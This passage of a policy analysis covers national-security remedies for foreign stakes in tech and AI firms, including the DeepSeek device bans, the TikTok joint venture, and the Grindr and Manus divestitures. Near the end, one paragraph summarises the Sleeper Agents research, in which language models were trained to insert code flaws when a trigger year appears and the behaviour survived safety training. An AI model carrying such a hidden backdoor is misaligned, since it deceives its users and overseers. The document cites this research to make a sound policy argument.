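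A government stake would also create a conflict of interest in foreign-investment reviews. Sam Altman discussed OpenAI's proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who both sit on CFIUS. As a shareholder, the government would gain from any foreign investment that raised OpenAI's valuation, while also judging whether that investment was safe. Mallaby raises a related worry about Intel, in which the government owns about 10 per cent. Lutnick reportedly urged other technology companies to buy Intel's chips. An analyst quoted by CTV News expected other countries to demand their own stakes and foreign customers to question whether American AI suppliers were neutral.

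### Keeping DeepSeek off official devices

Most governments that have acted against DeepSeek have told officials to stop using it but have not restricted its use by the public. Insurance Journal (2026) and Claims Journal (2025) list many of these measures, and Fortune (2025) describes the first wave in Asia.

| Place | Rule for officials | Rule for the public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Removal from civilian federal agencies, 2026; earlier bans by some agencies and states | None |
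| Australia | Ban on government systems and devices, February 2025 | None |
| Taiwan | Ban in government departments, February 2025 | None |
| Czech Republic | Ban across public administration, July 2025 | None |
| South Korea | Block on government devices, February 2025 | Two-month pause in new downloads |
| India | Finance ministry asked staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT, February 2025 | None |
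| Germany | No general ban reported | Regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app |
| Italy | Covered by the public block | Nationwide block, January 2025 |

This remedy fits the risk well. Officials know things that a foreign intelligence service wants, and a government can set rules for its own computers without a new law or a fight over free speech. Unlike the rest, India's finance ministry treated an American chatbot as the same kind of danger to confidential papers as a Chinese one.

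The American order is the broadest of the official bans. The Department of Homeland Security published it on 19 October 2026, although TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the underlying order to late July. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any other company's services that use its models, and bars them from buying more, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The department warned that sensitive data might reach China and that the models might contain malware.

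An American supplier that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers avoids the risk of sending prompts to China, but it may still face the separate risk of a hidden flaw, which would be copied along with the weights. Digital Rights Monitor quotes the Czech prime minister as saying that his country's ban covers products and services "provided by DeepSeek", so the ban may well not cover a copy that another company hosts.

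The wider rule will be difficult to enforce. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will struggle to find the model inside other companies' products, and that the order does not restrict private use. A supplier may not know which model its subcontractor uses. Agencies could require every software supplier to name the models in its product and report any change, which would also help them find models from other countries.

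### India's ban and Canada's change of course

India went much further with TikTok. On 29 June 2020 it banned the app and 58 others with Chinese links, two weeks after a border clash with China in which 20 Indian soldiers died. TikTok had around 200 million users in India. App stores removed it, internet providers blocked it, and the government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

The ban ended TikTok's business in India. Instagram launched its own short-video feature there within days, YouTube followed in September, and much of TikTok's audience moved to these American services. India therefore reduced its exposure to China partly by increasing its exposure to American companies. The ban also did nothing about the data TikTok already had, and Forbes reported in 2023 that TikTok and ByteDance employees could still look up information on former Indian users.

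A ban on an AI service would be easier to evade than the TikTok ban. GZERO Media points out that virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, make software hard to ban. They mattered less for TikTok because a video app is less enjoyable once a user's friends have left. A chatbot is just as useful when nobody else in the country uses it, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, users can run it without contacting the service.

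In November 2024, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian offices on national-security grounds but let Canadians keep using the app, as Global News reported in *Canada’s TikTok operations ban overturned by Federal Court*. This remedy was odd because it would have eliminated Canadian jobs and removed the local staff regulators could question, while the app went on collecting the same data.

On 21 January 2026 a court set the order aside with the consent of TikTok and the government, according to Mondaq. The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, then reviewed the case again and in March let TikTok stay under binding conditions. The Government of Canada's *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026) lists new controls on access to Canadians' data, stronger protection for children and an independent monitor to continuously verify the access controls.

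Canada thus let ByteDance remain the owner, under the kind of arrangement Washington had rejected. The new conditions at least address the data, which the closure order did not. The statement gives no deadline for appointing the monitor and names no specific penalty for a breach, so it is too early to call the Canadian approach a success. Canada has not given up heavier remedies. In June 2025 it ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all operations in the country, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions* (2026).

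### A worked case

Suppose an American AI developer is worth $200 billion. A state fund from a friendly country, which is not a designated adversary, offers $8 billion for 4 per cent of the shares and a board observer seat. It also offers $6 billion towards a 500-megawatt data centre in its own country, which would cost $15 billion at the price reported for Stargate UAE. The developer has 1.5 gigawatts of compute elsewhere, so the new site would supply a quarter of its total.

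CFIUS can probably review the share purchase because of the observer seat, if the developer counts as a sensitive business. The overseas data centre does not fall under CFIUS by itself. The reviewer should treat the two as one deal and settle the conditions on the data centre before clearing the share purchase. If the fund gives up its seat and withdraws the filing, the government will have to rely on export controls for the data centre, and those may be loose for a favoured country.

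| Condition | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No observer seat; only the financial reports other investors get | An observer would hear about unreleased models and security failures | Read every agreement and the list of people at board meetings |
| Disclosure of the fund's managers, co-investors and stakes in rival developers | The fund could pass on or compare what it learns | Annual statement, with changes reported in 30 days |
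| New review if the stake passes 5% or gains any right | Leaves room for a small later purchase, but not for growing influence | Share register and side agreements |
| Developer owns the chips and keeps the encryption keys at home | The fund would own part of the building but could not read the weights | Inspect the site and test who can unlock a stored copy |
| Only models already on sale run there, and no American users' conversations | Limits what a thief or the host government could take | Compare the files and traffic records with an approved list |
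| Customers' peak demand stays below the developer's capacity elsewhere | The developer could lose the site without cutting off customers | Switch the site's traffic off for a day, twice a year |

The fund may want a discount for giving up its board seat. With a 5 per cent discount, the developer would receive $7.6 billion instead of $8 billion. The $400 million difference is 0.2 per cent of the company's value, a reasonable price for keeping a foreign state off the board.

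The condition on capacity would cause the most trouble. Suppose customers need 1.3 gigawatts at the busiest hour and the developer uses the rest for research. If the host country cut the power, the remaining 1.5 gigawatts would still serve every customer, but research would slow. If customer demand grew by 5 per cent a month, however, it would pass 1.5 gigawatts in about three months. The developer would then have to add capacity elsewhere before taking on more customers, so it should do this calculation before it signs.

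A security officer and an outside auditor would monitor the arrangement. If they cost $25 million a year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of the fund's investment and a small fraction of what Project Texas cost to run. The agreement should also specify the consequences of a breach. If the fund obtained secret briefings, it would have to sell its shares within a year, and if anyone broke the rules at the site, the developer would stop sending chips there.

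The heavier remedies would add little. A separate board is meant to protect a business from its parent company, and this fund is not the developer's parent. A veto share would guard against a sale of the company, which nobody has proposed. Government departments could keep using the developer's models as long as their work ran in American data centres.

The answer would change if the fund came from a designated adversary, because its government could order it to exploit any access it had and forbid it to tell anyone. The reviewer should then refuse both the seat and the data centre. The answer would also change if the fund wanted to place its own engineers with the developer, since they would keep what they learned even if the fund later sold its shares.

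## Carrying out a forced sale: Grindr, TikTok and Manus

When no set of conditions is good enough, a government can order the owner to sell. Someone then has to define what must be sold, find a buyer the government will accept, and separate the business's data, code and staff from the seller's. The seller's own government may have to agree, and someone has to check afterwards that the separation has actually happened. A problem at one step tends to cause problems at others. For example, a buyer who cannot get the code may not want the business.

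Most of this work is needed only when the owner runs the business. If the United States ordered MGX to give up its stake in Anthropic, the fund would sell its shares and Anthropic would have nothing to separate. A 5 per cent discount for a quick sale would cost the fund over $1 billion. Grindr, TikTok and Manus were harder because each belonged almost entirely to the owner that had to sell.

### Grindr, a complete sale

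Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese gaming company, bought about 60 per cent of the American gay dating app Grindr for $93 million in 2016 and the rest for $152 million in 2018. Kunlun did not ask CFIUS to review either purchase. Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and, if they entered it, their HIV status. Reuters later reported that some engineers in Beijing could see this information. CFIUS never published its reasons for objecting, but blackmail is the obvious fear, since some users were bound to be soldiers or officials.

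In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020 and to keep sensitive data out of China in the meantime. Grindr was easy to separate from Kunlun because it was already its own company, with its own app and a headquarters in California, and had operated for almost seven years before Kunlun bought a stake. An American investor group, San Vicente Acquisition, paid about $608.5 million for Kunlun's stake of nearly 99 per cent, and the sale closed in June 2020. Kunlun received about two and a half times what it had paid, so a forced sale need not ruin the seller if the deadline leaves time to find a buyer.

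Beijing did not publicly object to the sale of Grindr. The app's technology was American, and China did not yet restrict exports of recommendation algorithms. It added them to its list of controlled technologies in August 2020, after Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

Verification was the weakest part of the sale. Shortly before it closed, Reuters reported that one of the buyers had business ties to an adviser to Kunlun. No inspector could rule out that someone in Beijing had kept a copy of the old data. The sale also left other ways to get the data. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Grindr users' locations had been on sale through advertising networks for years.

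### A year without enforcement

ByteDance's sale took far longer, partly because the government stopped enforcing the law that required it. TikTok shut down its American service on 18 January 2025, just before the ban began, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The service came back within hours, after President-elect Trump promised a delay. He then signed five orders telling the Attorney General not to enforce the Act.

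| Order signed | Length of delay | Delay ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 75 days | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 75 days | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 90 days | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 90 days | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 120 days | 23 January 2026 |

The Act allowed only one extension, which would have ended by 19 April 2025. None of the five orders made the required certifications to Congress, according to the court petition attached to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026). The deal closed 368 days after the ban was due to begin.

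Apple, Google and Oracle still faced enormous fines if a later administration enforced the Act as written, so Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. In its letter to Apple, the Department of Justice said that the company had broken no law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) called the legal theory in these letters radical because it would let a President set aside Congress's foreign-affairs laws whenever they were inconvenient.

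In the TikTok Act, Congress relied on the threat of fines to make app stores and hosting companies comply, and the President removed that threat by letter. A similar law against a foreign AI service would have the same weakness, because it would work only while the President was willing to enforce it.

### Beijing's consent

China's 2020 export rule gave Beijing a say over the sale of TikTok that it had not needed over the sale of Grindr. Fortune (2025) reported that a TikTok deal being negotiated in April 2025 collapsed when China backed out after Trump announced new tariffs. When the sale closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving it.

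The public does not know what China got in return. In *A TikTok 'Deal'?*, Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025) thought relaxing some trade restrictions would be tolerable, but feared concessions on something more important, such as the defence of Taiwan. When a government forces a foreign owner to sell, it gives the owner's government something to bargain with, and the security gained from the sale may be worth less than what is conceded.

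### Who owns the joint venture

On 25 September 2025 Trump declared that a planned joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the agreements to carry it out. They closed the deal on 22 January 2026. Caixin Global's *TikTok Completes U.S. Spinoff to Keep App Online* (2026) lists the main shareholdings, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* names the directors and values the venture at about $14 billion.

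| Holder | Share | Value | Connected director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% | $2.1bn | Kenneth Glueck |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% | $2.1bn | Egon Durban |
| MGX | 15% | $2.1bn | David Scott |
| Affiliates of earlier ByteDance investors | 30.1% | $4.2bn | Mark Dooley of Susquehanna |
| ByteDance | 19.9% | $2.8bn | Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive |
| New investors, by subtraction | 5% | $0.7bn | None identified |

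Two more directors, Timothy Dattels and Raul Fernandez, come from companies outside this list.

ByteDance's stake is just below the 20 per cent at which the Act treats a company as adversary-controlled. But the Act adds together the stakes of everyone based in an adversary country. If Chinese investors held just 0.1 per cent through the other shareholders, a stake worth about $14 million, the total would reach the threshold. A reviewer would need to trace the owners of the affiliates, which hold the largest block, to rule this out.

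The affiliates also matter to the government's claim that Americans own most of the venture. Oracle and Silver Lake, both American, together hold 30 per cent. The remaining investors, excluding MGX and ByteDance, hold 35.1 per cent, and Americans must own more than 20 percentage points of that for a majority. This is plausible, since Susquehanna, General Atlantic and Michael Dell's family office are all American.

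### The businesses ByteDance kept

The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, securing the algorithm, checking the software and moderating content. ByteDance's American subsidiaries kept advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and still connect American users with TikTok users in other countries. Tech Policy Press describes the commercial services as the most lucrative parts of TikTok's American business.

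This helps explain the price. Analysts had valued TikTok's American operations at $35 billion to $50 billion, and Axios cites estimates that advertising alone brings in roughly $14 billion a year. The court petition argues that the government steered the business to Trump's allies at a low price and rejected a $20 billion bid from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt. Another explanation, from Fortune (2025) in September, is that ByteDance could accept a low price because it would keep earning high-margin revenue from licence fees.

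The bids also covered different things. McCourt had said he would run TikTok without ByteDance's algorithm, whereas the winning group licensed the algorithm and left the commercial businesses with ByteDance, so the low price is weak evidence of favouritism. The buyers' political and financial ties to Trump are a better reason for Congress to ask for the bidding records.

### What retraining the algorithm can do

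TikTok's recommendation algorithm consists of code and a model trained on users' behaviour. The code determines which signals count, such as whether someone watches a video to the end. The model uses those signals to predict what will hold that person's attention. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. In an announcement posted by Silver Lake, the venture promises to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

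Training a new model from scratch would let the venture remove any bias that ByteDance had trained into the old one, but not a bias written into the code, such as a rule to show fewer videos with a certain label. Starting from ByteDance's existing model would be cheaper, but some of what that model had learned could remain.

In May 2026 Markey asked the venture whether it would retrain all of the core recommendation system or only parts of it, and when it would finish. He also asked what data would flow back to ByteDance, and whether ByteDance had handed over the source code once or would keep supplying it.

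Whether the licence is legal depends largely on the answer to the last question. Klonick and Rozenshtein thought that a single, complete transfer of the source code would probably satisfy the Act. A licence under which ByteDance supplied updates, fixes or technical support would almost certainly break it. Even a licence that needed periodic renewal would give ByteDance leverage over the American company, because ByteDance could make demands before each renewal.

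### Evidence of a continuing relationship

Without the licence agreement, outsiders have to infer which arrangement the parties chose, and most of the evidence suggests that ByteDance still supplies code. Trump's September order required "intense monitoring of software updates", and Klonick and Rozenshtein asked why that would be necessary if the two companies no longer worked together on the algorithm. Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the code was still made in China, although Oracle hosted the service in the United States. The venture also plans to review source code continuously, which makes more sense if ByteDance keeps supplying new code than if the venture is reviewing only its own engineers' work.

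The most damaging evidence against the TikTok deal came from the company's own lawyers. In May 2024 they told the appeals court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it, and would need ByteDance's software tools, which the Act prohibits. The joint venture began work 20 months later. TikTok may have exaggerated in 2024, when it was trying to show that a sale was impossible. If it didn't, ByteDance's engineers are probably still maintaining much of the code.

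A former employee, who joined the lawsuit against the deal as John Doe, alleges in the petition that the venture relies on ByteDance's engineers, lawyers and human-resources staff and uses its internal software for everything from expenses to collaboration. According to him, the venture's data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, including some in China, to search American users' data. He says the data scientists often send the results back to ByteDance, which gives it aggregated data (totals and averages rather than individual records).

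No court has tested these allegations. Doe has reasons to dislike the deal, since he lost his job and holds ByteDance stock units that he says the sale made less valuable. One easily checked claim in the petition is that Apple's and Google's American app stores still listed a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher in spring 2026. The listing doesn't show who can see users' data, but leaving it in place after a separation is odd.

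### The government's defence

The administration's fullest public defence of the venture's independence addresses a different legal question, whether TikTok is still banned from federal devices. The ban, passed in 2022, also covers successor apps "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owns. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the ban no longer applied. It argued that owning a company means controlling it, and that ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake gives it too few votes to change the board. It also argued that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app, because the venture was retraining the app's most important component.

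Russell Vought, the White House budget director, lifted the device ban on 10 August 2026, citing the lawyers' opinion as his basis (Vought 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objected that the 2022 law bans TikTok by name and that people still use the same app as before the deal. The lawyers' reading of "owned" is reasonable, since few people would say that a shareholder with a fifth of a company owns it. Their reading of "developed" is much less convincing, because it would also let an American supplier fine-tune DeepSeek's published weights and tell a government department that DeepSeek had not developed the result.

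The opinion also relies on the venture for its facts, repeatedly citing a letter of 6 March 2026 from the venture's general counsel, who described the company as independent of ByteDance. The lawyers took the President's finding of a qualified divestiture as given.

The deal probably satisfies the Act's limit on ownership, as long as there are no other Chinese holders. But it probably violates the ban on operational relationships, which expressly covers cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. The government's better argument is that Congress left this judgement to the President and he has made it, though that argument would apply even if he were plainly wrong.

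Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, noted that the deal closely resembles what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Oracle's hosting and code checks come from Project Texas, the programme that officials rejected in 2023. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, pointed out that earlier attempts to audit TikTok's code stalled because there was so much of it (FDD, 2026). The main improvement is that ByteDance no longer controls the company that applies the safeguards. In practice, the deal falls between a sale and a mitigation agreement.

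### Who can challenge the President's finding

Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, sued in March 2026, and Doe joined them in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government replied that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that a court could recognise.

The Act gives challengers 90 days to sue. The government counts from the September order, which would make the suit 71 days late. The challengers count from the deal's closing in January, 42 days before they sued. On 20 July the appeals court left the dispute over the deadline to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still open in mid-November.

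The question of injury may matter more. If shareholders in rival companies, a TikTok user and a former employee cannot sue, it is hard to think who could, since the buyers, ByteDance and the app stores all benefit from the finding. A future law of this kind could solve this by naming who can challenge a divestiture, or by requiring the government to publish the licence.

### A Gulf fund on TikTok's board

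The sale gave MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, more formal power at TikTok than it is known to have at any frontier AI company. MGX is one of the TikTok venture's three managing investors, and David Scott, its chief strategy and safety officer, is on the venture's board. Trump described the new owners as "Great American Patriots". The Office of Legal Counsel argued that Americans controlled the venture, but named MGX as one of the three companies that an informed person would call its owners.

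The Act permits this because the United Arab Emirates is not a designated adversary. MGX's role still weakens TikTok as a precedent for removing Gulf money from AI, because the government removed one foreign owner on security grounds and accepted in its place a foreign state fund chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Oracle holds the users' data, so MGX's board seat does not by itself give it access to that data, but a director will normally learn about security failures and product plans.

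### China's order against Meta

In the Manus case, it was China that ordered an American buyer out. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion.

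Manus's agent ran on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude, so Manus was not a frontier AI company, and Meta was mainly buying its software, customers and people.

China's commerce ministry began examining the purchase in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that runs China's investment reviews, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

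Manus had already left China for Singapore, and its buyer was in California, but China claimed power over the company because its technology and engineers had come from China. If China applies this approach widely, a start-up founded there may never be entirely free to sell itself to an American company, however early it moves. A foreign buyer would have to check where engineers wrote the first version of the product as carefully as it checks who owns the start-up's shares.

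A Chinese regulator cannot enforce such an order in an American court, but China had other ways to apply pressure. The founders were in China. Meta's social networks are blocked there, yet Chinese advertisers paid the company more than $18 billion in 2024 to reach customers abroad. Losing even an eighth of that for a year would have cost Meta more than it paid for Manus. This is a likely reason Meta complied, so China might find it harder to enforce the same order against a buyer with no Chinese revenue.

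The exit bans worked because they kept the people whose knowledge Meta was paying for in China. They may also encourage future founders to leave China before they have built anything the government wants to keep.

### How far the unwinding has gone

Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by 11 June Meta had put up a barrier between its data systems and Manus's and told employees to phase out their use of the product. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Lee (2026) reported the next day in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus.

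On 11 August, three and a half months after the order, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)). Grindr's sale took 13 months from Kunlun's agreement with CFIUS, and TikTok's took more than five years from Trump's first order. Manus had spent so little time inside Meta that it still had its own product and brand.

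The separation also affected users. Manus said it would delete whatever "certain users" had created since 29 December, the day Meta took over. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, gave the deletion date as 24 August, which left people less than two weeks to save their work. Manus cited regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world" without naming them. It may have meant the American rule against giving China access to bulk personal data, which could apply if Manus returned to Chinese ownership.

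The financial outcome is less clear. If the founders' $1 billion were the whole purchase price, Meta would lose about half of what it paid. Undoing the purchase also requires deciding who returns the money, because part of Meta's payment went to Manus's earlier investors, who had no role in the security dispute.

Meta had access to Manus for more than five months before it put up the barrier. China could make Meta return the company, but Meta's engineers would still know how the agent worked. An inspector might confirm that Meta had deleted Manus's code from its main systems, but could not rule out that someone had kept notes or built the same ideas into a Meta product.

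### Chinese limits on American money

In 2026 Chinese authorities also told AI companies to refuse American capital unless they had official approval. This is much easier to carry out than the Manus order because there is no completed deal to undo. But informal guidance is less predictable than a published rule, because founders cannot look up which investments are acceptable. They would also find it hard to appeal against a refusal.

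American rules on outbound investment also prohibit some of the deals the guidance covers, so a Chinese developer that wants American money may now need both governments to allow it. The most likely alternatives are Chinese state funds, Gulf investors and stock market listings. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Beijing can't fully control who invests in a listed company, because small foreign shareholders are as hard to identify in Hong Kong as in New York. If private developers turn to state funds instead, Washington will find it easier to argue that the Chinese government controls them.

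### Why an AI company is harder to separate

Manus relied on other developers' models. If a government ordered the sale of a company that trains its own models, the seller could keep much more of what it had sold.

| What changes hands | What the old owner may keep | Evidence a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hidden copy | Records of every download since the owner gained access |
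| Training code and methods | Notes, and whatever its engineers remember | A list of everyone who opened the files |
| Users' conversations | Old backups | Deletion tests on planted accounts |
| Staff | Informal contact with former colleagues | Payroll, reporting lines and closed accounts |
| Compute contracts | Control of the site, if it owns the data centre | Leases and supply agreements |
| Later versions of the model | The power to withhold them | The buyer's own training team and budget |

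An inspector can check that the buyer received a complete set of the model's weights, but cannot prove that no other copy exists. Even if the foreign owner keeps a copy, the sale can stop it from reading future conversations or switching off the service. But if the government's aim is to keep the model's abilities from a foreign state, the sale comes too late once the owner has had access to the weights.

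Training methods are harder to contain than model weights, because a researcher who knows which data and techniques worked can save a new employer months of failed experiments without taking any files. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and an American or European court would not let a government stop founders from leaving the country to protect a trade secret. The buyer needs these researchers and founders to stay with the company, so it may have to spend part of the purchase price on persuading them.

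The buyer of an AI developer also gets a product that soon becomes outdated. If open-weight models stay as close behind closed ones on cyber tasks as they were in AISI's tests, a closed model that received no updates after a sale would lose its lead in about half a year. The buyer therefore needs enough researchers and compute to train the next model itself, whereas Grindr's new owners could run the same app for years with modest changes.

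A buyer that can't develop new versions of the technology itself will be tempted to license them from the seller, as TikTok's American owners apparently did. That would be riskier with a language model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A buyer that retrained a licensed model on its own data could therefore leave a hidden instruction in place, and reading the weights would not reveal it.

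Timing is the easiest of these problems to fix. While CFIUS reviews a deal, it can order the parties to keep their businesses apart. For an AI company, such an order should bar the buyer's staff from opening the weights, training code or users' conversations until the review ends. A short delay is a small burden compared with trying to reverse five months of shared access. This only works if CFIUS learns of the deal early, which is another reason to require filings for purchases of AI developers.

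The law should also allow the seller to help for a limited time. The TikTok Act makes no exception for a handover period, so a President could either shut the app down or approve a deal that seems to break the law. A sale order for an AI company could give the seller's engineers six or twelve months to train their replacements, with a list of permitted tasks, supervised accounts and a date on which every account closes. Before the sale closed, the buyer would have to show that it could train the next model without the seller's engineers.
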